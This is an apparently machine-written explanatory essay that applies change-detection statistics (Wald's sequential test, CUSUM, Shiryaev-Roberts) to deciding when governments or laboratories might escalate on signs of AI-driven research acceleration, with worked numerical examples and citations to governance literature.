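# Change detection and optimal stopping as models for when to escalate on signs of AI acceleration

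## Escalation as a decision about when to stop waiting

Change detection is the branch of statistics concerned with detecting, from a stream of noisy measurements, that the process behind them has changed. In *Quickest Change Detection*, Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) describe a decision maker who observes a random process whose statistical properties change at some point, and who wants to detect the change early without declaring it before it has happened. The first methods came from factory quality control, where they were used to tell whether a machine had drifted out of adjustment. Engineers and epidemiologists have since applied them to computer networks, earthquakes and epidemics. Optimal stopping, a related branch of probability theory, deals with choosing when to stop waiting for more observations and act.

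The same problem has come up in AI. AI systems do a growing share of the work of building AI, which may at some point make progress much faster. Governments and laboratories track indicators of the pace of progress, meaning any measured series that bears on it, such as benchmark scores or the share of research work that AI does. Escalation means moving to a stronger response, such as closer inspection, a mandatory wait before the next model, or a halt, because the evidence of acceleration has crossed a set threshold. New readings keep arriving, so each month governments and laboratories choose whether to escalate now or wait for the next one.

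### How AI research could speed itself up

AI R&D automation means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. The *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that AI agents now write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. According to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the AI company Anthropic reported in August that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI R&D work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

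The worry is that automating AI research could create a feedback loop. Only some thousands of people work on the most advanced AI systems, and software copies easily, so automating their work could add the equivalent of millions more researchers. These automated researchers would help build better successors, which would do still more research. GovAI argues that if the loop is strong enough, years of progress could fit into months. A period in which AI-driven research makes AI progress much faster than before is called takeoff.

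AI acceleration might not happen. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop where experts from companies, government and academia kept talking past each other because they had different models of automation. In one model, AI gives a small boost at first, perhaps 20%, which then compounds to tenfold, a hundredfold and beyond. In a second, the compounding dies out because each round of research yields too little to drive the next. A third applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about bottlenecks. Suppose AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged. A project that took 100 days now takes 28, a speed-up of about 3.6, and no further gain on the automated part can raise the speed-up above 5. In a fourth, the "expanding pie" model, progress may be very fast but keeps creating new kinds of work that only people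 can do.

Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence will settle this in advance, since each camp can explain away what it sees. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, one side could see a limit on their general intelligence and the other a tooling problem that would soon go away. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees agreed that recursive improvement, in which AI systems keep building better successors, is possible, but disagreed about when it might come and how to govern it.

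This limits what we can conclude from a change-detection alarm. A good rule can detect that the pace has doubled, but for a while the same readings would fit both the start of a takeoff and a doubling that is all the bottlenecks allow.

By late 2026 people were nonetheless proposing to act on such readings. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines American legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors with no human intervention. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies that such a law would bind. GovAI also wants a speed limit on capabilities, and wants companies to be required to report indicators. To enforce a speed limit, somebody has to decide from noisy data whether it has been exceeded. Such a decision could be needed soon. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic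 in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, put the company's recent progress at about twice its earlier pace. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself had just said it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

### Two ways to be wrong

A decision-maker who escalates when nothing has changed has raised what statisticians call a false alarm. It holds up research for no reason. Amodei favours slowing down, but still acknowledges that doing so would delay benefits in medicine and science, and that authoritarian states could get ahead if development stops. A false alarm probably also makes the next alarm harder to act on, because the people raising it have already been wrong once.

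The other error is to escalate late. Toner and colleagues point out that faster progress leaves people less time to notice new capabilities, understand them and intervene, and that people's grip on the research itself loosens as AI does more of it. AISI adds that a speed-up could outpace efforts to measure capabilities and test safeguards. Lateness is therefore worse here than in a factory, where a month of bad parts does about the same damage whichever month it is. After an acceleration, AI progresses more during each month of delay than it would in a normal month.

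For a given stream of data, a rule that reacts sooner to a real change will generally also raise more false alarms. Changing the alarm threshold only trades delay against false alarms, but better data can reduce both.

### Forecasting, looking back and keeping watch

Much of the argument about AI acceleration mixes up three tasks. A forecaster estimates whether or when an acceleration will come. A retrospective analyst searches a complete record for the month in which the pace changed. A monitor must decide after each new reading whether the change has already happened. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the last two tasks as offline methods, which locate changes in retrospect, and sequential methods, which try to detect them in real time and as soon as possible.

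Someone looking back from December can use the readings from September to November to show that the pace changed in August, but nobody had those readings in August. A clear break on a chart is therefore weak evidence that anyone could have acted on it in time. For the same reason, a monitor who sees no clear break yet can't conclude that the pace hasn't changed.

Another problem with forecasts, according to *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021), is that surveys of expert timelines don't show why the experts disagree or what would change their minds, and give little idea of which warning signs to look for. The paper proposes choosing milestones in advance. Experts would list the milestones on the way to some transformative event, map which of them depend on which, and pick out those that underpin many others. It calls these milestones "canaries", after the birds that warned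 coal miners of bad air.

The proposal covers what to watch, but not how sure anyone must be that a milestone has been reached, how often a canary would give a false alarm, or how much time would remain afterwards. A milestone is also reached only once, whereas the pace of progress can be measured every month, and repeated measurements make it possible to work out a rule's error rates before anyone uses it.

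### The vocabulary, with an example

Suppose a monitor receives one reading of AI progress each month, such as the monthly gain in a capability index, a single number per AI model that analysts estimate from many benchmarks. The readings average 1 unit before the change and 2 units after it, with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. This is easier than monitoring in practice, because the monitor knows both averages and gets every reading on time. Even so, the noise is as large as the change, and a reading from before the change will exceed one from after it about one time in four.

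The reading in month $n$ is $x_n$. The **change point**, $\nu$, is the unknown time when the process shifts from the normal regime to the accelerated one. Here the shift happens at the end of month $\nu$, so the first accelerated reading is $x_{\nu+1}$.

A **stopping rule** determines, using only the data so far, whether to raise the alarm now or wait for the next reading. If $\tau$ is the month of the alarm, whether $\tau = n$ may depend only on $x_1, \dots, x_n$. "Escalate the first time a reading exceeds 2.5" is a stopping rule. It is a simple version of the control chart that Walter Shewhart devised for factories, and it uses only the latest reading. "Escalate in the month the pace doubles" is not a stopping rule, because nobody can observe that month directly.

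Two numbers describe how well a rule does. The **detection delay**, $\tau - \nu$, is the time from the change point to the alarm when the alarm comes after the change. The **mean time between false alarms**, $E_\infty[\tau]$, is the average time until the rule raises an alarm when nothing has changed. The subscript $\infty$ means that the change never comes.

Under the single-reading rule, a normal month exceeds the threshold of 2.5 with probability 0.067, so false alarms come every 15 months on average. That is frequent for a rule that might halt a research programme. An accelerated month exceeds 2.5 with probability 0.31, so the average delay in detecting that progress has doubled is 3.2 months. Raising the threshold to 3 lengthens the average interval between false alarms to 44 months and the average delay to 6.3 months. At 3.5, false alarms come about every 13 years, but the average delay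 is 15 months.

Much of that delay comes from throwing old readings away. To add readings up sensibly, the monitor needs a common unit of evidence, and the **log-likelihood ratio** supplies it. This is the logarithm of how much more probable a reading is under the accelerated regime than under the normal one. With $f_0$ for the probability density of a normal reading and $f_1$ for that of an accelerated one,

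$$\ell(x) = \log \frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)} = \frac{(x-1)^2 - (x-2)^2}{2} = x - 1.5.$$

A reading of 1.5, halfway between the two averages, is no evidence for or against acceleration. Higher readings are evidence for it, and lower readings are evidence against it. Because the noise is independent from month to month, the probabilities of successive readings multiply, so their log-likelihood ratios add.

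The **information rate** is the average log-likelihood ratio gained per reading after the change. Statisticians know it as the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D(f_1 \| f_0) = E_1[\ell(x)] = 2 - 1.5 = 0.5 \text{ per month},$$

where $E_1$ is the average under the accelerated regime. Before the change the average is $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$, so the evidence drifts down in normal times and up afterwards. A likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 corresponds to a total of $\log 20$, or about 3, which takes roughly six accelerated months to build up.

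For a shift of size $\delta$ in noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the information rate is $\delta^2/2\sigma^2$, so it falls with the square of the shift. Xie and colleagues give an example with a shift of only 0.1 in noise of standard deviation 1, which provides a hundredth as much information per reading as a shift of 1. Nobody could see the change by eye. They ran a standard detection rule on a simulated sequence with the change at sample 500, and it raised the alarm 60 samples later, which would be five years with monthly readings. With the alarm threshold halved, the same rule gave a false alarm at sample 112. The 60-sample delay was also rather lucky, since Veeravalli and Banerjee needed around 500 samples for the same shift with a different rule.

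Eight months of invented data illustrate the calculation in the easier example. The pace doubles at the end of April, so $\nu = 4$, but the monitor does not have this information.

| Month | Reading $x$ | Log-likelihood ratio $x - 1.5$ | Probability under acceleration ÷ probability under normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.6 | −0.9 | 0.41 |
| February | 1.9 | +0.4 | 1.49 |
| March | 1.2 | −0.3 | 0.74 |
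| April | 0.3 | −1.2 | 0.30 |
| May | 2.4 | +0.9 | 2.46 |
| June | 1.3 | −0.2 | 0.82 |
| July | 2.9 | +1.4 | 4.06 |
| August | 2.1 | +0.6 | 1.82 |

February looks faster than June, even though only June is abnormal. A monitor who escalates at any reading above 1.8 raises a false alarm in February. The rule with a threshold of 2.5 does not trigger until July, a delay of three months. With a threshold of 3, it still has not triggered by the end of August.

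Adding up the evidence does better, provided the monitor knows which month to start from. From May to August the log-likelihood ratios sum to 2.7, so those four readings are about 15 times as probable under acceleration as under the normal regime. From January to August they sum to only 0.7, a ratio of 2 to 1, because the four normal months contribute −2.0.

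## Wald's sequential test: has progress already sped up, yes or no?

The readings from May to August favour acceleration by about 15 to 1, but the monitor still needs to know whether that is enough to act on. In the **sequential probability ratio test** (SPRT), which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, the monitor sets the odds required for action before the first reading arrives. The test assumes that all the readings come from one regime, either normal or accelerated, and that the monitor wants to find out which.

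### Adding up to a boundary

The monitor keeps a running total of the log-likelihood ratios, $S_n = \ell(x_1) + \dots + \ell(x_n)$, and each month compares it with an upper boundary $b$ and a lower boundary $a$. If the total reaches $b$, the monitor stops and concludes that progress has accelerated. If it falls to $a$, the monitor stops and concludes that progress is normal. While the total is between the boundaries, the monitor waits for another reading.

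The boundaries depend on how often the monitor is prepared to be wrong. Let $\alpha$ be the probability of declaring an acceleration when the pace is normal, and $\beta$ the probability of declaring the pace normal when it has accelerated. Wald's formulas are

$$b \approx \log\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad a \approx \log\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}.$$

*The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, gives a short proof of the inequality behind the formulas for $a$ and $b$. Every sequence of readings that ends at the upper boundary is at least $e^b$ times as probable under acceleration as under the normal regime, so the same is true of their combined probability. That combined probability is $1-\beta$ under acceleration and $\alpha$ under the normal regime, so $1-\beta \geq e^b\alpha$. Treating this as an equality gives the formula for $b$, and the same argument at the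 lower boundary gives $a$.

With both error rates at 5%, the boundaries are $\pm\log 19$, or about ±2.94. The monitor stops when the evidence reaches 19 to 1 in either direction. A test that began in May would total 2.7 by the end of August, so it would still be running. One more average month under acceleration would add 0.5 and take the total past the upper boundary.

The expected length of the test comes from a result called Wald's identity: the average total at stopping equals the average number of readings times the average amount that each reading adds. Under acceleration the test ends at the upper boundary 95% of the time and at the lower one 5% of the time, so

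$$E_1[\tau] \approx \frac{0.95 \times 2.94 - 0.05 \times 2.94}{0.5} \approx 5.3 \text{ months}.$$

The example is symmetrical, so a correct finding that nothing has changed takes just as long on average.

A monitor could instead fix the number of months beforehand and then check whether the average reading is above 1.5. The average of $n$ readings has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, and 1.5 lies half a unit from each of the two possible true averages. For 5% errors, that half unit must equal 1.645 standard deviations, which gives $n = (1.645/0.5)^2 \approx 10.8$ months, about twice as long as the SPRT needs.

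These SPRT figures are approximate because the total usually overshoots the boundary it crosses. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, point out that Wald's formulas don't account for this, and so guarantee only that the two error rates add up to no more than $\alpha+\beta$. Slightly wider boundaries of $\log(1/\alpha)$ and $\log\beta$, here ±3.00, keep each rate within its own limit.

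Overshoot matters in the example because one month's noise is a third of the distance to the boundary. The average overshoot is about 0.7, which lengthens the test to nearly 7 months and lowers both error rates to about 3%. A fixed-length test with error rates that low would take 14 or 15 months, so the SPRT still takes about half as long.

### Wasted ammunition and an optimality theorem

*Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (Conversable Economist, 2020), a blog post, draws on the recollections of W. Allen Wallis, who directed a wartime group of statisticians at Columbia University. Tests of new ordnance required thousands of rounds, and a Navy captain complained to Wallis that an experienced officer could often see after a few hundred that a new design was much better or much worse than hoped. Wallis and the economist Milton Friedman thought a formal rule might let tests stop early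 in such cases, but they doubted they could work out the mathematics quickly enough, so they took the problem to Wald. Wald first suspected that such tests would be weaker than the existing ones. Two days after their first meeting, he phoned to say that they were stronger and that he knew how to construct them. The theory went into a restricted government report, and Wald made it public in *Sequential tests of statistical hypotheses* (1945).

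Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, then proved that any test whose two error rates are no higher than the SPRT's needs at least as many readings on average, both when the pace is normal and when it has accelerated. The MIT notes call this result "unexpectedly strong". A test with error rates that low can't be faster than the SPRT on average in one case, even if it takes longer in the other.

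The theorem requires both hypotheses to be exact, as they are in the example, where the average is either 1 or 2. The readings must also be independent and all follow the same distribution. A real capability index could easily break the independence condition, for instance if one strong model lifted several months' readings in a row. According to Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues (2025), in *Change, dependence, and discovery*, the proof fails for dependent readings, though the statistician Tze Leung Lai showed in 1981 that the SPRT is still close to optimal when the permitted error rates are very small and the average log-likelihood ratio settles down fast enough. The theorem also covers only the average number of readings, so an unlucky run of middling readings can keep an SPRT going well past the 11 months of the fixed-length test.

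The SPRT takes longer to reach a verdict when the truth lies midway between its two hypotheses. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, simulated an SPRT that had to decide whether a coin was fair or came up heads 60% of the time, with both error rates set at 5%. A fixed-length test needs 280 tosses. The SPRT averaged 138 when the coin was fair and 139 when it was biased. With a coin that came up heads 55% of the time, it averaged 235 tosses and called the coin biased in about half the runs. The corresponding case in the monthly example is a pace of 1.5 units, where a monitor using the SPRT would wait longer than usual and be about equally likely to get either verdict.

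### Why repeating an ordinary test fails

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time if it is run once, on an amount of data chosen beforehand. A monitor who runs it every month on all the readings so far risks a false alarm each time. Each new test raises the overall risk, though by less than 5 percentage points, because successive tests share most of their data. If nothing has changed and the monitor tests each month whether the average reading differs from its normal value, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 8% after two tests, 14% after five, 19% after ten and 25% after twenty.

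The chance of a false alarm keeps rising as more readings come in. Ramdas and Wang note that someone who keeps collecting data will typically be certain to get a "significant" result eventually, which statisticians call sampling to a foregone conclusion. This happens because the threshold for significance, measured on the sum of the deviations from normal, rises only with the square root of the number of readings, and noise alone eventually crosses any threshold of that kind. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) credits a 1969 paper by Armitage and colleagues with describing the problem.

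In *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) measured the effect in simulated surveys where respondents chose between political candidates at random, so no feature of a candidate influenced the choice. They tested one feature after every tenth respondent, from the 100th to the 2,500th. By the last test, the ordinary 5% test had falsely detected an influence in about 35% of the simulations, while a test built for continuous monitoring had done so in less than 5%.

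An analyst who retests the trend in AI capabilities after every new model, and announces the first significant break, makes the same mistake. The published result may look like a single test at the 5% level, but readers can't correct for the earlier tests unless they know how many there were.

### Evidence as a gambler's winnings

The SPRT avoids this problem even though the monitor looks every month. The likelihood ratio behaves like the fortune of a gambler who starts with 1 dollar and bets each month that progress has accelerated. Each reading multiplies the fortune by $e^{x-1.5}$. In the normal regime this factor averages exactly 1, so the bets are fair. The gambler loses money in most months, but a few large wins make up for the losses.

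Ville's inequality limits how well anyone can do in such a game. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) illustrates it with a sequence of fair bets, in which the chance of ever doubling your money is at most one half. By the same reasoning, the chance of ever multiplying it by 20 is at most one in 20. If it were higher, a gambler who started with one dollar could stop at 20 dollars and profit on average, which is impossible with fair bets. A monitor who raises the alarm when the likelihood ratio reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often they check and however long they watch.

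In recent years statisticians have generalised this idea. An **e-value** is any measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 when nothing has changed. An **e-process** is a running series of e-values that keeps this property whenever the analyst chooses to stop. The likelihood ratio is the standard example. Statisticians call tests based on e-processes "anytime-valid".

Ramdas and Wang explain that Wald designed one stopping rule with known error rates, whereas an e-process also allows for unplanned stops. If a minister demands an answer in the fourth month, the monitor can report the likelihood ratio as it stands, and the 5% guarantee for a ratio of 20 still holds. A second team can also take over, collect new readings and multiply its own e-value by the first team's. That could help if a government office had to continue an assessment that a laboratory had begun.

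Anytime-valid tests give up some sensitivity in return. Molitor and colleagues reanalysed a survey of about 18,000 Europeans on which asylum seekers they would accept. With the full sample, ordinary intervals excluded zero for 24 of 27 effects, while anytime-valid intervals excluded it for 20. The 20-to-1 threshold is also stricter than it needs to be. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) notes that a nominal 5% test may, for instance, raise false alarms only 3.2% of the time, and that an analyst who commits to a final date can use a lower threshold.

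### When the acceleration comes later

The SPRT assumes a single regime throughout, which makes it little help if progress is normal when monitoring begins and accelerates two years later. The test will probably reach its lower boundary within a year and stop, with the correct conclusion that nothing has changed, so it will not be running when progress accelerates.

The monitor could remove the lower boundary, so that the test can end only in an alarm. Fischer and Ramdas call this version the power-one SPRT, because it is certain to raise the alarm eventually if the accelerated regime holds from the start. But in the normal regime the total falls by an average of 0.5 a month. After 24 normal months it stands near −12, and the gambler's dollar has typically shrunk to about six millionths of a dollar. If the pace doubles at that point, the total has to climb from −12 to 2.94 at 0.5 a month:

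$$\frac{12 + 2.94}{0.5} \approx 30 \text{ months}.$$

Every additional normal month before the change adds about a month to the detection delay. The false-alarm guarantee still holds, but the rule has become too slow to be useful. Even the single-reading rule with a threshold of 3.5 would detect the change in half the time on average.

The same thing happens on a small scale in the eight months of invented data. At the end of August, a test that began in January still needs four or five more average months to reach the boundary, while one that began in May needs one more.

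But nobody watching in real time would know to begin in May. A monitor who looks back in August and starts the sum in May because the readings picked up then biases the test toward acceleration, and the 5% error rate no longer applies. Restarting the test after each verdict of "normal" is valid and keeps the total from falling far below zero, but the 5% then applies to each run separately, so false alarms will recur for as long as monitoring continues. The CUSUM rule refines this idea by resetting the total whenever it drops below zero.

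### Is the limit exceeded now?

The SPRT does suit a one-off check of whether something is currently above a set threshold. Suppose a law requires escalation once AI systems complete more than a certain share of a company's research projects with only high-level supervision, and an inspector has to determine whether that share is 50% or 60%. The inspector draws projects at random from the last quarter and examines them one by one. Because the projects all come from the same period, the share can't change partway through the test, and random sampling from a long list makes the draws nearly independent.

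The arithmetic is the same as for Ramdas and Wang's coin. With error rates of 5%, the inspector would examine about 140 projects on average instead of 280. If the true share were 55%, the inspector would need about 235 and would be roughly as likely to clear the company as to find against it. A legal threshold for such a test therefore needs two shares, one at which the inspector should almost always order escalation and a lower one at which the inspector should almost never order it. The closer the two shares are, the more projects the inspector has to examine.

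Monthly readings of the pace of progress are harder to use this way, because an assessor would have to fix the starting month in advance, a typical verdict would take five to seven months, and the pace would have to stay the same throughout.

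## CUSUM and the price of fewer false alarms

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a rule that keeps the SPRT's running total but never lets it fall below zero. Each month the monitor adds the new log-likelihood ratio to the total, and writes down zero if the result is negative:

$$W_n = \max\bigl(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ell(x_n)\bigr), \qquad W_0 = 0.$$

The monitor raises the alarm the first time $W_n$ reaches a threshold $h$. Statisticians call this rule **CUSUM**, short for cumulative sum. According to Veeravalli and Banerjee, Page wanted a scheme that was easy to run and worked well in factories, and did not try to prove that it was the best possible. Proofs by other people followed 17 and 32 years later.

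### What the reset does

On the eight months of invented data, in which the pace doubles at the end of April, the two totals look like this:

| Month | Log-likelihood ratio | SPRT total from January | CUSUM total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| February | +0.4 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| March | −0.3 | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| April | −1.2 | −2.0 | 0 |
| May | +0.9 | −1.1 | 0.9 |
| June | −0.2 | −1.3 | 0.7 |
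| July | +1.4 | +0.1 | 2.1 |
| August | +0.6 | +0.7 | 2.7 |

For most of the summer, the SPRT total is only recovering from its fall during the normal months. The CUSUM total never falls below zero. In the normal regime it is at zero in about half of all months, so it is at zero or a little above when an acceleration begins, whether that happens after two years or twenty. With a threshold of 3, the CUSUM alarm then comes after about 6.4 months on average, compared with about 30 for the SPRT after two normal years.

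CUSUM also solves the problem of where to start the sum. Its total always equals the largest sum the monitor could get by starting in some past month and adding up to the present. In August, the largest sum starts in May, so the CUSUM total matches that of a test begun in May. The monitor's best estimate of the change point is April, the last month when the total was zero.

Choosing the starting month with hindsight biases an SPRT toward acceleration, and CUSUM chooses it that way every month. A CUSUM total of 2.7 therefore doesn't mean odds of 15 to 1 in favor of acceleration. Normal progress alone takes the total that high about once every seven years, and the monitor has to set the threshold by how often normal progress would reach it.

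Because CUSUM keeps resetting, the SPRT's 5% limit on ever raising a false alarm no longer holds. CUSUM is certain to raise one eventually, whatever the threshold, and the monitor can only choose how long that takes on average. A mean time between false alarms of ten years means roughly a 10% chance of a false alarm in any one year, and 63% over a decade.

CUSUM also beats judging each reading on its own when false alarms must be rare. If both methods raise one false alarm every 15 months, the single-reading rule takes 3.2 months to detect the doubled pace and CUSUM takes about 3.0. At one false alarm every 13 years, the delays are 15 months and 6.9 months. A tutorial for the statistics software JMP compares the two methods for changes in either direction. To detect a shift as large as the noise, the single-reading chart needs 44 readings on average and CUSUM needs about 10, even though CUSUM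 raises slightly fewer false alarms.

### Why the delay grows with a logarithm

For a shift as large as the noise, tables from the software company SAS give mean times between false alarms of 39, 118, 335 and 931 months at thresholds of 2, 3, 4 and 5. The average delays are 4.5, 6.4, 8.4 and 10.4 months. Each extra unit of threshold therefore adds about two months of delay and roughly triples the time between false alarms.

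The two months are easy to explain. After the change the total climbs by the information rate, $D = 0.5$ a month, so one more unit takes $1/D = 2$ months. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) turns this into a bound. From the change point onward, the CUSUM total is never below that of an SPRT begun at that moment, so CUSUM raises the alarm no later. By Wald's identity, the average delay is at most

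$$\frac{h + \text{average overshoot}}{D}.$$

We can analyze false alarms using the gambler who bets on acceleration. Suppose a new gambler arrives with 1 dollar every month, and all of them keep betting. In the normal regime the bets are fair, so after $n$ months the gamblers together hold $n$ dollars on average, which is what they brought. Because the bets are fair, the average amount they hold when the alarm sounds also equals the average number of months before the alarm.

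CUSUM raises the alarm when the richest gambler has $e^h$ dollars. The whole group must then have at least $e^h$ dollars, so at least $e^h$ months must have passed on average:

$$E_\infty[\tau] \geq e^h.$$

A monitor who wants a mean time between false alarms of $\gamma$ months can therefore set $h = \log\gamma$. When $\gamma$ is large the overshoot hardly matters, and the average delay is roughly

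$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\log \gamma}{D}.$$

Detection delay grows roughly with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms, which is the central result of change detection. Making false alarms ten times as rare adds about $\log 10 / D$ to the delay, or 4.6 months in the example, whether the monitor goes from one false alarm a year to one a decade or from one a decade to one a century. This added delay is short only if the information rate $D$ is high. With a tenth of the information per reading, it would be nearly four years.

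The bound on false alarms is very loose. At a threshold of 3, it guarantees an average of only $e^3 \approx 20$ months before a false alarm, while the actual average is 118. *Sequential change-point detection* proves the same bound by dividing the normal period into stretches, each ending when the total returns to zero or reaches the threshold $h$. Each stretch has a probability of at most $e^{-h}$ of ending at the threshold, so a false alarm takes at least $e^h$ stretches on average. This helps explain the gap, because the bound counts each stretch as a single month, though many last longer, and ignores overshoot, which makes the true probability lower than $e^{-h}$.

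### The longest delay a rule can have

The average delay depends on when the change comes and on the readings just before it. If the total is at 2 when progress accelerates, the alarm will come sooner than if the total were at 0. No rule has the shortest delay for every change point. For example, a monitor that lowered the threshold every March and raised it for the rest of the year would be unusually quick to catch an acceleration that began at the end of February. Theorists therefore compare rules by their worst-case average delay.

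Gary Lorden, a mathematician at Caltech, proposed the strictest version in 1971. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, a survey of Lorden's work, trace much of that early research to collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Lorden's measure takes the least favourable change point and also the least favourable readings before it:

$$\sup_{\nu \geq 0}\; \operatorname{ess\,sup}\; E_\nu\bigl[(\tau - \nu)^+ \mid x_1, \dots, x_\nu\bigr].$$

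Here $E_\nu$ is the average when the change comes at the end of month $\nu$, the plus sign counts a false alarm as zero delay, and "ess sup" is the largest value over all past readings, ignoring those with probability zero. In 1985 Moshe Pollak proposed a milder measure, which keeps the least favourable change point but averages over the earlier readings, given that no false alarm has occurred:

$$\sup_{\nu \geq 0}\; E_\nu[\tau - \nu \mid \tau > \nu].$$

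An SPRT without a lower boundary has an infinite worst-case delay on Lorden's measure, because its total can be arbitrarily far below zero when the change comes. For CUSUM, the worst case is a total of zero when the change comes, as happens when the acceleration starts with the first reading. Lorden's and Pollak's measures therefore agree for CUSUM, and the 6.4 months in the example is the worst case on both.

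Lorden proved that CUSUM is close to the best possible rule when false alarms are rare. The proof begins with any test that has at most a probability $\alpha$ of ever raising a false alarm. A combined rule starts a fresh copy of this test every month and raises the alarm as soon as any copy does. This rule runs for at least $1/\alpha$ months on average before a false alarm, and it detects a change at least as fast as a single copy started at the change point. CUSUM is the combined rule when the test is an SPRT without a lower boundary.

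The harder half of the proof shows that no rule with a mean time of $\gamma$ between false alarms can have a worst-case delay below $\log\gamma / D$ by more than a fraction that shrinks to zero as $\gamma$ grows. This limit applies to every method of analysing the readings, and CUSUM reaches it.

In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is optimal even when false alarms are not rare. For any $\gamma$, if the monitor sets the threshold so that the mean time between false alarms is exactly $\gamma$, no rule that meets the same requirement has a shorter worst-case delay on Lorden's measure.

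Under the example's assumptions, this theorem implies that no analysis of the same monthly readings, however sophisticated, can guarantee an average delay of four months whatever the earlier readings were, with only one false alarm in ten years. To cut the guaranteed average delay from 6.4 months to four, the monitor needs better data or must accept more false alarms. A monitor who assumes something about when the change is likely to come can do better on average, but loses the worst-case guarantee.

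The theorem assumes independent readings and exact knowledge of both regimes. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe how, in 1998, Tze Leung Lai extended Lorden's result to readings that depend on each other. A generalised CUSUM is still close to optimal when false alarms are rare, but the monitor has to know how each reading depends on the ones before it.

Worst-case measures can seem too pessimistic for a process that isn't trying to evade detection. Moustakides later gave them an interpretation, summarised by Veeravalli and Banerjee, in which an opponent chooses the change point to make the delay as long as possible. The resulting delay is Lorden's if the opponent can see the readings, and Pollak's if the opponent knows only how the rule performs on average. A company that could see a regulator's running total and choose when to speed up its research would be the first kind of opponent. It would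 gain little against CUSUM by waiting for a good moment, because the total is at zero half the time.

### The Shiryaev-Roberts rule

The gamblers also suggest another rule, which is to watch the group's total wealth instead of that of its richest member. This is the Shiryaev-Roberts rule, named after Albert Shiryaev and S. W. Roberts, who proposed versions of it in the 1960s. The monitor calculates

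$$R_n = (1 + R_{n-1})\,e^{\ell(x_n)}, \qquad R_0 = 0,$$

and raises the alarm when $R_n$ reaches a threshold. CUSUM uses only the most suspicious starting month, whereas this rule adds up the evidence for all of them. It is also the limit of Shiryaev's rule for a known prior probability of change, as that probability goes to zero.

In the invented data, $R_n$ is about 1 in April, 5 in May, 24 in July and 45 in August. The threshold for one false alarm in ten years is about 67, so the rule would not yet have raised the alarm, and neither would CUSUM with a threshold of 3. One more average accelerated month would trigger both.

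Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009), in *Numerical Comparison of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, calculated how much the choice between the two procedures affects detection delay. For a shift as large as the noise and one false alarm per 100 readings, the worst-case delay is 5.9 readings for CUSUM and 6.7 for Shiryaev-Roberts. When the change comes after many false alarms and restarts, Shiryaev-Roberts is provably the best rule, but its delay is 5.5 readings against 5.6 for CUSUM, a difference of about four days with monthly data.

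The delays of the two rules differ more when the shift is small. For a shift of a tenth of the noise, with the same frequency of false alarms, the worst-case delay is 56 readings for CUSUM and 72 for Shiryaev-Roberts. For a distant change, the delays are 48 and 40. Someone who monitors a weak indicator and expects the acceleration to be years away therefore has some reason to prefer Shiryaev-Roberts, but either rule is adequate for cases like the worked example.

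### What a false alarm costs in months

Exact delays for CUSUM require numerical calculation, but David Siegmund published a good approximation in 1985. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, use it because it is simple. The average time to an alarm is

$$E[\tau] \approx \frac{e^{-2\Delta b} + 2\Delta b - 1}{2\Delta^2}, \qquad b = h + 1.166,$$

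where $\Delta$ is the average monthly movement of the total before any reset, and the 1.166 corrects for overshoot. In the example $\Delta$ is −0.5 before the change and +0.5 after it. Take $h = 3.01$, so that $b = 4.176$. In the normal regime the formula gives

$$\frac{e^{4.176} - 4.176 - 1}{0.5} \approx 120 \text{ months},$$

and after the change

$$\frac{e^{-4.176} + 4.176 - 1}{0.5} \approx 6.4 \text{ months}.$$

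To handle a different level of noise, the monitor measures the readings and the threshold in units of the noise. With a standard deviation of 0.5 the shift is twice as large as the noise and $\Delta$ is ∓1; with a standard deviation of 2, $\Delta$ is ∓0.25. The average delays in months are then:

| One false alarm in | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1 | Noise 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.7 | 4.3 | 9.2 |
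| 10 years | 2.3 | 6.4 | 16 |
| 100 years | 3.4 | 10.8 | 32 |

The more exact SAS tables differ from these figures by about a tenth of a month where the two can be compared.

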